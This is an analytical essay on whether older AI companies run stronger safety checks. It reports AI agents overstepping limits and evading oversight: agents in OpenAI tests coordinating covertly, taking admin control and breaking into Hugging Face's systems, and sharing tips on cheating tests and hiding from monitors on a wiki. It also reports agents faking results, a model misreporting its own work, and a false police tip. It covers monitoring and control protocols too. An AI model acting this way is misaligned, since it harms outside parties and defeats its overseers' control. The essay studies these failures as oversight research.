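The reply is less convincing on whether the boldest company has to be young. OpenAI had billions of dollars from Microsoft. The Justice Department dated Google's change of pace to Microsoft's deal with OpenAI and its plans for Bing, so much of the threat came from an old company. OpenAI was young and Microsoft was old, but neither had a large search business to protect.

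The pressure has also continued now that the leading young companies have more to lose. Google had caught up by May 2026, when 900 million people regularly used its Gemini chatbot, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *How Google is starting to win the AI race* (2026). By July, its most powerful new model was months late. Axios' *Google’s slump in AI race driven in part by low morale* (2026) reports that executives at rival laboratories mocked the smaller models Google released in the meantime. One of them, Alexandr Wang, who wrote "Gemini who?", was at Meta, a company founded in 2004.

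## Whether older companies review their models more thoroughly

If older companies have more checks, Microsoft and Google should review their models more thoroughly than OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI do. Outsiders rarely see a safety review, so most comparisons rely on what companies publish about their reviews. Two groups have scored this material, and neither ranked Microsoft or Google first.

### Six companies compared

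Stelling and colleagues scored each of the twelve frameworks from 0% to 100% on 65 criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework scored 0% if it did not mention a practice, 50% if it described the practice in some detail but left important gaps, and 100% if the description was exemplary. Definite promises scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider". The median score was 18%. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would have scored 54%.

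The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers more than frameworks. The institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, especially AI. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, such as tests for dangerous capabilities, whistleblower protection and the handling of serious incidents. They used evidence from before 3 June 2026. Microsoft was not included.

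The table combines the two sets of results. For each company the index covers, the reporting column begins with the company's grade for sharing information. Anthropic's framework score is for its May 2025 policy, which it has since rewritten.

| Company | Founded | Reporting record | Framework score (2025) | Index grade (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 1975 | Promises to publish its models' capabilities and limitations | 18% | Not graded |
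| Google | 1998 | B−; safety report on Gemini 2.5 Pro came weeks after launch | 20% (Google DeepMind) | C (Google DeepMind) |
| Meta | 2004 | D+; publishes scenarios of how its models could cause catastrophes | 21% | D+ |
| OpenAI | 2015 | B−; published no system card for GPT-4.1 | 33% | C |
| Anthropic | 2021 | B+; publishes the standing instructions it gives its models | 34% | C+ |
| xAI | 2023 | D; launched Grok 4 without a model card | 16% | F |

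From Microsoft down to Anthropic, the framework scores rise as the companies get younger, which is the opposite of what the premise predicts. But xAI, the youngest, has the lowest score. Six companies are too few to conclude much from this. If the scores were in random order, there would still be about a 7% chance that at least five of the six would line up perfectly with age, in either direction.

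Including the other frameworks in the study weakens the pattern further. Of the twelve companies, the six founded before 2005 (Microsoft, NVIDIA, Amazon, Google, Naver and Meta) scored 17% on average, and the six founded in 2015 or later (OpenAI, G42, Cohere, Anthropic, Magic and xAI) scored 21%. This difference is small compared with the range among the young companies, which scored from 8% to 34%. The older ones scored between 10% and 21%. G42's score, one of the better ones among the young companies, also needs a caveat because SaferAI, the organisation behind the study, had helped G42 write its framework.

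Young companies also ranked at both ends of the index. Anthropic and OpenAI took the first two places, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, all founded in 2023, took the last three. Differences between founders might explain some of this spread, although Elon Musk helped found both OpenAI and xAI.

Grades also change too quickly for age to be the cause. Between the December 2025 and July 2026 editions, Meta rose from sixth place to fourth and xAI fell from fourth to seventh, although both companies had aged by the same seven months.

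### What older companies bring with them

Age might still help with particular checks. An older company had internal auditors, security staff and named managers for each kind of risk long before it built a frontier model, and it could extend their work to AI.

Stelling and colleagues found some signs that older companies review their models more thoroughly. Microsoft scored highest on internal audit, with 50%, while seven of the twelve companies, including OpenAI, scored zero. Microsoft also scored highest for naming the executives responsible for managing risks. Amazon scored highest on protecting its models from theft, with 74%, compared with 40% each for Anthropic and OpenAI and zero for xAI. Amazon's framework has nearly three pages on security and lists the encryption standards the company uses. NVIDIA, founded in 1993, scored highest on risk culture, partly because it promises regular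 safety drills.

However, the only evidence that Microsoft leads on audit is a statement that the framework is subject to the company's "broader corporate governance procedures, including independent internal audit". The auditors might examine whether Microsoft's AI tests are effective, or only whether staff filled in the forms.

Older companies did worse on board oversight. Only two of the twelve companies, OpenAI and Naver, scored above 25% for having a board committee that oversees AI risk. Both scored 90%. Naver is a South Korean internet company founded in 1999. OpenAI earned its score with a safety committee that can review management's decisions and demand reports. Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta all scored 10% or less.

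A zero means that a company's framework does not mention a practice, but the company may still have it. Meta, Amazon and NVIDIA scored zero on internal audit, yet they almost certainly employ internal auditors, as is standard for large listed companies. It is unclear whether those auditors look at AI risk.

Scores can also overstate how carefully a company reviews its models. A company would score well if it wrote a detailed framework and ignored it, or set a danger threshold so high that no model reached it before causing harm. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge these limits, but argue that companies should publish this information anyway, so a low score still describes a real failing. That is fair, but the failing is one of disclosure, and a company that tests carefully but describes its testing briefly will rank below one that tests carelessly and describes it at length.

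xAI's framework illustrates the gap between writing and doing. An early draft contained specific thresholds for dangerous capabilities. In July 2025 xAI released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattacks. The final framework came out the next month without them.

Rankings depend on what the scorer counts. In the framework study, Meta scored one point higher than Google DeepMind because it made more explicit commitments about monitoring and about modelling how a disaster might unfold. AI Lab Watch, which assesses a wider range of safety work, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%.

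The index reduces this problem by using system cards, test results and a survey, but can't eliminate it. The five companies that returned the survey (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai) also took the first five places. Careful companies may be more willing to answer questions, but the index also gives credit for answering, and graders have less evidence in favour of companies that don't answer.

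### How long OpenAI tests its models

There is less evidence about how companies review their models in practice than about what their documents say. More of the evidence about practice comes from OpenAI than from its rivals, mostly from unhappy staff. The best-known example concerns how long OpenAI spends testing its models.

OpenAI hired about 50 outside academics and experts to look for dangers in GPT-4, which it released in March 2023. They had six months, according to the Financial Times' *OpenAI's red team* (2023). One of them, the chemical engineer Andrew White, used the model to suggest a new nerve agent.

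OpenAI spent much less time testing GPT-4o in the spring of 2024. The model was the company's first big chance to apply its new Preparedness Framework. Three people familiar with the tests told the Washington Post, in a report that the Sun Journal republished, that safety staff felt pressure to rush the tests before a launch in May. "We basically failed at the process," one of the three said. The testers fitted the evaluations into a single week, and the company had invited employees to a launch party before the tests began.

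OpenAI replied that it "didn't cut corners", although it acknowledged that the launch had been stressful. A representative of the team that ran the tests said a week had been enough to complete them. The team had rehearsed beforehand and arranged for human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. It had also agreed with senior executives that if the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested.

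The fallback was a good idea because it let staff report a bad result without cancelling the launch. But the team had to warn the Safety Advisory Group that it would have little time to study the results. The representative conceded that this was not the best approach and recalled the team's conclusion: "Let's not do it again." OpenAI promised to allow more time in future.

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that testers had only days to examine o3, a more capable model. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push* reports that some evaluations lasted less than a week, and quotes a tester who thought the company should have become more cautious. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* describes two further complaints:

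- OpenAI had committed to tests in which staff give a model extra training on specialist material, to see how dangerous a determined user could make it. It had reportedly done this only with older, less capable models.
- Some tests used checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved before its development is complete. A former employee called this bad practice, since the public gets a different version.

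OpenAI answered that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models and that automation had sped up its tests. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, thought the company balanced speed and thoroughness well.

OpenAI's answer has some merit, because elapsed time is only a rough measure of care. Automated tests can put more questions to a model in a weekend than 50 part-time experts can in months. But they work best for dangers that testers already know how to look for. Windows Central reports that GPT-4's testers discovered dangerous capabilities two months into their work. A week of tests would probably have missed those capabilities unless the testers had already suspected them.

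Regardless of how useful the tests were, OpenAI spent less time testing o3 than GPT-4, even though it was more than two years older by then, as well as larger and richer. This is the opposite of what we would expect if companies reviewed their models more thoroughly as they aged. The Financial Times' sources blamed competition with Meta, Google and xAI for the shorter tests.

Outsiders know less about how long OpenAI tested its 2026 models. OpenAI says it has given outside organisations access to early checkpoints and to models with fewer safeguards. Starting before a model is finished gives testers more time, but the complaint about checkpoints applies again. Testing with fewer safeguards helps them learn what a model can do when its protections fail.

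OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July 2026, after a preview restricted to "trusted partners". Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #77* that the US government had asked for the restriction to allow time to assess the model's capabilities. The delay is therefore poor evidence about OpenAI's own checks. In the same month, the Future of Life Institute advised OpenAI to evaluate the risks of wide internal use of a model before that use begins, instead of afterwards.

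Pressure to shorten testing may increase. OpenAI's AI agents now add over three days' worth of research for each day of work by its human researchers, according to Fortune (2026). Suppose that developing a model takes nine weeks and testing it takes one. If development becomes four times as fast and testing still takes a week, testing will take up almost a third of the schedule instead of a tenth, and managers will see it as an obvious place to save time.

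### Late and missing safety reports

In 2025 three developers released important models without the usual safety report, called a system card or model card, at launch. Google, then 26 years old, launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in March and published a report weeks later, which critics found short on detail. OpenAI, then 9, launched GPT-4.1 in April and said it would not publish a report. xAI, then 2, launched Grok 4 in July and published a report about six weeks later.

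OpenAI at least gave a reason, saying that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model. According to CyberScoop, the company's framework applies to a release that could plausibly reach a danger threshold not covered by an earlier safeguards report, and OpenAI wrote in 2023 that it would concentrate its testing on models more powerful than the industry's best.

It makes sense to spend less effort reviewing a less capable model. But OpenAI decides for itself which models count as less capable, and outsiders have trouble checking that decision when it publishes no system card. Security researchers had raised concerns about GPT-4.1.

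GPT-4.1 was part of a pattern of OpenAI launching products without first publishing a safety report. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) is dated 8 August, nearly three months after the model's launch. By then, the Washington Post had already reported the one-week tests. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* records that OpenAI also launched Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports, before publishing its safety report in early 2025.

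xAI's omission is the hardest of the three to defend. Its framework had promised to share test results, and Californian law now allows fines of up to $1 million for breaking such promises. A late report means that people used the product for weeks before anyone outside the company could examine the case for its safety, though it doesn't prove that the tests were late or careless.

A year later, the three developers looked less alike. The Future of Life Institute gave OpenAI and Google DeepMind both a B− for sharing information. OpenAI ranked first for assessing risks because it ran a broad set of tests and used various outside testers. Google DeepMind had extended its framework to cover manipulation, models that pursue the wrong goals, and models used inside the company.

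xAI got a D for sharing information. The reviewers found no test results on whether its models could carry out AI research, and no procedure that linked crossing a danger threshold to a decision about release. They saw no evidence of a meaningful safety team. By then, the 27-year-old company and the 10-year-old one had similar records, and the 3-year-old was far behind. This is some support for the idea that a very new company lacks checks. Anthropic, however, published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy when it was two.

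### Two releases that bypassed a check

A company may also have a formal check and release a product without applying it. Microsoft writes that it and OpenAI set up the processes for a joint Deployment Safety Board in 2021. The board is supposed to review models with certain capabilities before they are first released or used in a product. Microsoft says the companies used this process for GPT-4.

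In 2022 Microsoft quietly tested a new version of its search engine, Bing, in India. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, later told the New York Times that some colleagues believed it contained GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. He said he had heard that Microsoft went ahead without approval from the two companies' joint board. He also said that OpenAI's safety procedures rarely seemed to slow anything down.

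A Microsoft spokesman at first denied that the test had used GPT-4. The Indian news site Madhyamam reports that the company confirmed in 2026 that it had, after an investigation by the New Yorker. The claim that the board had not approved the test comes from people at OpenAI, but more than one account supports it, including *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of a book by the journalist Keach Hagey. Microsoft's statement that the board reviewed GPT-4 could also be true, if the review took place after the Indian test and before the public launch.

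Microsoft, which was 47 years old, bypassed the check. OpenAI, which was about seven, had wanted to wait and had advised against the test, according to Madhyamam. But OpenAI gave the breach little attention afterwards. Jacob Hilton, a researcher there, described it as "kind of completely ignored". Tasha McCauley, an OpenAI director, heard about the test informally after a board meeting at which Altman had not mentioned it.

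The directors had a similar experience with ChatGPT in November 2022. Helen Toner, who was on the board at the time, said on a podcast in 2024 that nobody had told them about the launch in advance and that they learned of it on Twitter (Fortune, 2024). PYMNTS reports a broader accusation that Altman repeatedly gave the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. In one example from Hagey's book, Altman reportedly told the directors that the joint safety board had approved three controversial enhancements to GPT-4, and Toner later found that it had approved only one. Ilya Sutskever, another director, made a similar allegation in memos to his colleagues, according to a copy of the New Yorker's investigation on Readwise.

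Bret Taylor, who became the board's chairman after Altman's brief dismissal in 2023, answered Toner by citing a law firm's review, which concluded that the old board had not dismissed Altman over concerns about product safety. That conclusion is about why the board dismissed Altman and does not contradict what Toner said about ChatGPT.

The launch of ChatGPT is still a weaker example than the Indian test, where a board existed specifically to approve such releases. OpenAI called ChatGPT a research preview, and outside developers could already use closely related models. OpenAI's managers may have sincerely thought the launch was too minor to take to the board of directors. But they were the ones proposing the release, and they misjudged how much it would matter.

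OpenAI's 90% for board oversight reflects a committee that can review management's decisions and a board that can reverse them. The 2022 board also had considerable power, which it used a year later to dismiss the chief executive, but it could not review the launch of ChatGPT because it did not know about it.

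## How warnings were handled before OpenAI's July 2026 security incident

Another failure to pass on information at OpenAI had worse results in July 2026. AI models that the company was testing for hacking ability entered outside computer systems, including those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI staff had noticed signs of trouble three times in the previous seven weeks, but none of these warnings led to a lasting stop.

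The models were working as agents, meaning they used software tools to carry out long tasks on their own. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, so a check at public launch would not have applied to it.

### What staff knew, and when

OpenAI's technical report on the incident dates the first of these warnings to around 26 May. An OpenAI team saw an agent using a shared internal service as a message board where agents could leave notes for one another. The team also saw agents using the internet without permission.

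OpenAI does not identify the team, so it is unclear whether its members could have stopped the work themselves. Nearly six weeks later, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents still did not know about the message board or understand why it mattered.

On 27 June a monitoring tool reported suspicious activity in the research network. Security staff traced it to agents in a test of hacking ability and found that the agents were using the message board. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. The word "advised" leaves unclear whether they had the authority to stop the test or could only make a recommendation to the people running it. They had also missed the most serious problem. OpenAI later found that agents had gained administrator-level control of the shared service on 26 June.

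The service broke down late on 4 July under the volume of agent activity. After an alert the next day, responders found evidence of the break-in. That day they took the service offline, withdrew the agents' credentials and began to close the weaknesses they had found, so they clearly had the power to act. But what the internal team had seen in May had not reached the leaders in charge of the response, and apparently neither had the discovery security staff made on 27 June, eight days earlier. So information was getting lost among the people who handled incidents, as well as between the researchers and the security staff.

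OpenAI restarted its hacking tests on 7 July. Its report does not name the person who approved the restart. The company had fixed the weaknesses it knew about, but OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that it did not yet understand the wider implications of the messages and the internet access. Someone who knew the whole history might have asked whether the agents would find another way to send messages and reach the internet, which they did by the end of 8 July.

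Between 11 and 13 July, agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face announced a security incident on 16 July, and OpenAI contacted it the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. On 19 July, an alert about activity in OpenAI's own systems led staff to investigate and begin halting the tests. They connected the two events on 20 July and told Hugging Face, and OpenAI made its role public on 21 July.

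Staff had reported by 23 July that all work with that family of research models had stopped, but they later found another version still running and shut it down on 29 July.

OpenAI's technical report says that, in hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while the shorter post says they "should have". Hindsight makes the pattern look clearer than it was, since security staff at a large company see many odd events that turn out to be harmless. That is a reasonable excuse for May, when one team saw some strange behaviour, but a weaker one for 5 July, when responders had evidence that an intruder had taken control of a system the agents used.

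### The emails to executives

Months before the incident, two employees emailed top executives because they were worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests, according to The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026). The newspaper saw the messages.

The evidence about how OpenAI responded to the warnings is weaker. Executives reportedly answered that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so the models could be released on time. According to a longer extract in Business Standard, workers not authorised to speak publicly said that OpenAI added no security measures in response. OpenAI says it is committed to safety and acts promptly on problems reported to it.

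If the workers are right, the executives had the information and the power to act on it, but put the schedule first. That would make the cause of this failure different from those in May and June. Clearer reporting lines would help warnings reach executives, but wouldn't stop executives from rejecting them.

Independent security researchers told the newspaper that OpenAI had at first disregarded them too. They said they had found flaws that let them read employees' internal communications, and others that could have exposed the company's code and its users' chats.

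Another warning may have been missed. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, describes how OpenAI's agents turned a little-used programming site into a message board for about two months. Independent researchers counted more than 15,000 edits by AI agents, which shared tips for cheating on tests and hiding from human monitors. The site's moderators began deleting the pages in June.

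OpenAI confirmed the episode only after Reuters reported it in September. Unnamed employees said they had known about it for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone, which does not fully address the accusation about executives. The company has not said when it learned of the wiki, so outsiders cannot tell whether anyone at OpenAI knew before the tests restarted on 7 July.

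### The rules OpenAI added

OpenAI published its technical report on 26 August, along with a plan to prevent a repeat. The plan covers monitoring, authority and deadlines.

OpenAI uses AI to read the reasoning its models write as they work and to flag signs of cheating or attempts to get around restrictions. Before July, it did this for many of its most advanced training runs and most internal use of coding agents, but not for the tests involved in the incident. OpenAI now requires this monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, uses tools in a test or in reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). For its newer Astra models, the rule covers all tool use.

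OpenAI had also turned off some of its usual safeguards during the tests to measure the models' full abilities. That is a good reason to remove a filter that makes a model refuse to hack, but not to leave out a monitor that only reads what the model writes, because the monitor does not stop the model from showing what it can do.

OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. But the company improved the monitoring using what it learned from the incident, so the estimate probably overstates how well it would catch a new kind of misbehaviour. Nolan also reports that OpenAI's own tests found Astra's written reasoning reveals substantially less about possible misbehaviour. The monitoring may therefore be weaker for the models that need it most.

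An earlier alert would have helped only if someone had acted on it, and staff had already received alerts on 27 June and 5 July.

OpenAI is writing rules on which kinds of behaviour staff must report, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve its restart. The triggers for a report will include attempts to get past a boundary and unauthorised coordination between agents, which is almost exactly what the internal team saw in May. The rules will become part of the company's existing plan for responding to AI safety incidents. Much of this was still only planned in August, when OpenAI wrote that it was "developing" the triggers and a tool that would let responders halt tests across the company.

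OpenAI wants the monitoring system to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. The most severe alerts page people at any hour, who may then end the experiment. If they cannot confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm, the company expects them to pause the work. OpenAI is also building a way to end a test automatically if nobody responds.

When staff were unsure on 27 June, the test continued because nobody saw enough reason to stop it. Under the new rule, a severe alert stops the work unless someone can show that nothing is wrong. Arnold worried that colleagues can always dispute the evidence for a pause, and they still can, but the work now stops during the dispute.

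Suppose a company monitors 10,000 test runs a week and one of them is dangerous. If the monitor flags the dangerous run and one in every 200 harmless ones, staff get about 50 false alarms along with the real one. A responder who dismissed every alert would be right about 98% of the time, so staff would learn to let the work continue.

In the same example, the rule will make the company pause about ten harmless runs a week if even a fifth of the false alarms take staff more than half an hour to clear. Managers will be tempted to reduce that number by classifying fewer alerts as severe, which would weaken the rule without changing its wording.

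The responders on 27 June knew the alert was not a false alarm, because they had found the agents using the message board. The rule would therefore have required a pause, but only if the system had rated the alert as severe.

### Do failures create rules?

OpenAI's response is a clear example of the first premise, that mistakes lead organisations to add checks. The company describes most of its new requirements as a response to the incident, although it gives the abilities of its upcoming Astra model as a separate reason. It also says many of its new training methods were in development well before July.

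Only the last of the failures led to new institutional checks. After the 5 July break-in, OpenAI changed software and credentials but restarted the tests two days later. It drew up new rules about monitoring and authority only after its agents had harmed another company and the public knew. If this is typical, companies respond to internal near misses with repairs and add institutional checks only after outsiders are harmed.

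Schulz's explanation of rule-making at Stanford, that unfamiliar cases prompt new rules, fits this case well. OpenAI says that agents' behaviour does not always fit the usual categories of safety and security incidents. Security staff, who are used to checking for intruders, had less reason to ask why programs inside the company were leaving notes for each other.

OpenAI made some of the rules during the emergency. It dismissed three safety researchers around the beginning of October, two of whom had worked on the investigation. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni write that the investigation had no precedent and that "internal policies were being developed in real time". They say Korbak, the technical contact for an outside investigator, tried to follow the policies as they stood. They ask OpenAI to set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations.

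The letter gives the fired employees' side of a dispute, and they have an obvious interest in showing that the rules were unclear. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports OpenAI's position that it fired them for mishandling sensitive information. But their complaint points to a problem that defenders of light process tend to overlook. When a company has few written rules, employees can move quickly until something goes wrong, and then they may not know which of their actions the company will treat as misconduct.

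David Robinson, who says he led the writing of OpenAI's launch safety reports, resigned in the autumn after three and a half years at the company. In an essay in The Atlantic, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), he objects to OpenAI's whole approach, which he describes as trial and error that "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures". He says the failures are growing as the systems become more capable.

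This directly challenges Altman's case for learning from gradual release. That method works if each failure produces a rule that prevents a repeat, and if the company and everyone else can survive the failures. Stelling and colleagues doubted that AI companies could rely on this, because some harms are irreversible. The break-in at Hugging Face was serious but survivable, and OpenAI calls it a "warning shot".

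### Similar incidents at Anthropic, Google and Meta

Models from developers other than OpenAI also entered real systems during tests. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar cases in the following weeks. Google confirmed in September that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems, according to The Indian Express.

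Anthropic disclosed four such incidents between 30 July and 9 September. Its own assessment, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), explains that the models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic thought the models had ignored evidence that their surroundings were real, but it found no attempt at concealment.

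In October Anthropic reported further unintended actions by its Claude models on real websites. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 had sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam and seems to have done little harm, but the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Anthropic responded to the wider findings by suspending live internet access for all its internal tests, another rule adopted after a failure.

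Anthropic took far longer to deal with the tip than OpenAI took to deal with the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI's staff began investigating about eight days after the break-in began, and told Hugging Face the next day. The two cases are hard to compare, because one false message on a public website is much easier to miss than a large attack that also disrupts the company's own systems. But Anthropic came first in both safety rankings, so its delay shows that a good framework does not guarantee quick detection.

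The known incidents are probably only some of the total. METR, a research organisation that studies the risks of AI systems, has documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, left test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Such a count is weak evidence of which company is safest, because a developer that runs more tests, checks the results more closely or publishes more of its findings will have more known incidents than a careless and secretive one.

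### What each of the four views predicts

Once OpenAI understood what had happened, it corrected its mistakes quickly, as people who see having little formal process as an advantage would expect of a young company. It began stopping the tests on the day of the alert, told Hugging Face the next day, and published a long report and a set of new rules within six weeks. It also paused some of its training.

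The case against approval layers holds up fairly well. OpenAI had tested the environment that was supposed to contain the models, so another manager asked to approve the hacking tests in advance would probably have said yes. The button that let Toyota's workers stop the line is a better comparison, because OpenAI's staff noticed the problem while it was happening but either had no way to stop the work or had no reason to think they should.

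Speed did not help in the weeks before detection. Running a test on the company's own computers was less reversible than it looked, because somebody had to know there was a reason to switch the test off. By 19 July, the agents had already broken into another company.

The result best fits the view that missing checks endanger outsiders. Hugging Face had no say in how OpenAI ran its tests, but the agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, and its staff had to clean up. The monitoring that OpenAI now thinks would have given more than a day's warning was not running on those tests. OpenAI did have monitoring tools, on-call staff and an incident plan, which produced two alerts before the break-in. But it lacked a rule for when an alert should stop a test, and a person who could see all the warnings together.

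The July 2026 incident is hardest to explain for those who think a new company can design better checks. OpenAI's framework covered both hacking ability and loss of control over a model, so the company had named the right dangers in advance. But the harm came from the safety review itself, during tests OpenAI ran to find out how dangerous its models were before releasing them. The framework dealt mainly with what models might do after deployment, and less with what they might do during testing.

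The new 30-minute rule is better evidence for this view, since it addresses a danger that older companies' rules did not cover. However, it came after the accident, and older industries also added their checks after accidents.

If competition matters most, we would expect safety work to give way to release dates, and young and mature developers to have similar accidents. Both seem to have happened, although the best evidence that safety work gave way is the anonymous account of how executives answered the two employees. Competition does not easily explain why the leaders handling the 5 July incident did not know what other staff had seen. Rushing may have left people less time to talk to each other, but large organisations also fail to pass on information when they have no rivals, as NASA did the night before *Challenger*'s launch.

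The companies' ages explain little of this. When the incidents became public, Anthropic was about 5 years old, OpenAI 10, Meta 22 and Google about 28. Google and Meta did not avoid this kind of accident, so the checks that older companies accumulate do not reliably prevent it.

That rules out only the strongest version of the age explanation. In a weaker version, older companies, like established airlines, have fewer incidents or notice them sooner. Checking this would require knowing how many tests each company ran and how long it took to detect each incident, which lists of disclosed incidents do not show.

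Age may also matter less for AI companies than it did for airlines. An established airline in the 1990s had decades of experience doing what a new one was trying to learn. Google has decades of experience keeping human intruders out of its network, but, like its younger rivals, it has only recently begun testing agents that can break out of it.

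## Whether a company's own checks hold when they cost time and money

A company can publish a framework, appoint a safety officer and test every model without changing its plans. These checks matter only if they sometimes change a decision the company wanted to make.

It is hard to tell from approvals alone whether a company's safety review works. If a company reviews twenty models and approves them all, its engineers may have fixed the dangerous ones early because they expected the reviewers to object, or the reviewers may have been willing to approve anything. A cancelled launch is clearer evidence that the review works, because the company has given up something it planned to sell.

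OpenAI loosened its safety policy in April 2025, and Anthropic loosened its own in February 2026. Yet both companies chose to wait several times between August and November 2026. These were the main cases:

| Decision | What prompted it | How long | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses some training (August) | The Hugging Face break-in, and signs that a new model was extremely good at hacking | Two weeks, and longer for the largest run | Delayed research and more monitoring |
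| OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra (September) | Poor results in tests of the model's behaviour | Permanently | A product due out in October |
| Anthropic delays training its next model (November) | A higher standard of safety and security | At least six weeks | Part of its position in the race |
| Anthropic waits before using new models for research (November) | The danger of AI speeding up its own development | 14 days per frontier model | Slower research |

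### OpenAI's pause in August

Immediately after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models in research systems where they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. Staff then decided case by case what could safely resume. The company also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It used the time to secure its research systems and extend its monitoring.

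Meanwhile, tests suggested that Astra, an unreleased model not involved in the break-in, might meet the Critical threshold for hacking. OpenAI concluded on 6 August that it could not rule this out. The next day, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it announced a pause in all work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until 28 August.

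Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reports that OpenAI had never before paused any of its AI development over safety, and that its framework committed it to a pause once a model reached the Critical threshold. OpenAI adopted the framework in 2023, when a model this good at hacking was still hypothetical, so an old promise seems to have restrained the company when the danger arrived.

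The announcement does not name the person who ordered the pause. The framework leaves such decisions to OpenAI's leaders, so the rule depended on their willingness to apply it.

OpenAI describes "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gives no total. Experts told Forlini that the computing power used to investigate the break-in probably cost between $4 million and $15 million, which is little for a company of OpenAI's size. The new monitoring will probably cost much more, because it uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. If OpenAI spent $500 million a year on computing power for such work, monitoring would add about $100 million.

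A continuing cost like this is a better sign of commitment than a short pause because the company has to keep paying after the public loses interest, though it is also easier to cut quietly.

The pause was narrow, and smaller training runs, evaluations and product work continued. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, less than four weeks after the first warning. By then the company had concluded that the model did meet the Critical threshold. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that only a small group of trusted testers would get access to the model's strongest hacking abilities.

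OpenAI itself judged that the safeguards were good enough for release. One of its tests imitated the July incident by giving models very hard hacking exercises and a chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the exercises. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to attack those systems in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. The company credits several long-running projects for Astra's better behaviour, so much of the improvement might have come without a pause.

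### A cancelled launch

OpenAI planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October. The model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without human help. But on 28 September the company confirmed that it would not release the model because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, as Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*.

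The model had done badly in tests of alignment, or how well a model does what people want. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, says it was worse than the previous version in two ways. It was less honest with users about what it had and had not done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools and services when this might be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was not reliable enough to release safely.

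This is the clearest case of a check changing a decision. Staff stopped the launch because of test results when it was only days or weeks away.

OpenAI's decision to hold back a coding agent that lied about whether it had finished a job is weaker evidence that the company would protect outsiders even when that hurt its customers. Such an agent is a bad product, so OpenAI also had a commercial reason to hold it back. A harder case would be a model that customers loved but that endangered other people.

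OpenAI also had another product to sell. It announced a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so the cancellation seems to have delayed the company by weeks rather than months.

### Anthropic's delay in November

Anthropic initially said, on 14 August, it would not have to pause work on its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

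Two and a half weeks later, Anthropic disclosed that it had slowed some work after its models took unauthorised actions. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company paused some training environments while it added real-time monitoring and strengthened the barriers around them. The company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and product teams stopped developing new features. Each reassigned team had to meet set security criteria.

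These arrangements address two problems Arnold thought would make a pause fail. Staff had other work, so they were not idle and pressing managers to restart. The teams also had a standard to meet, which makes it harder to declare the work finished just because everyone is tired of it.

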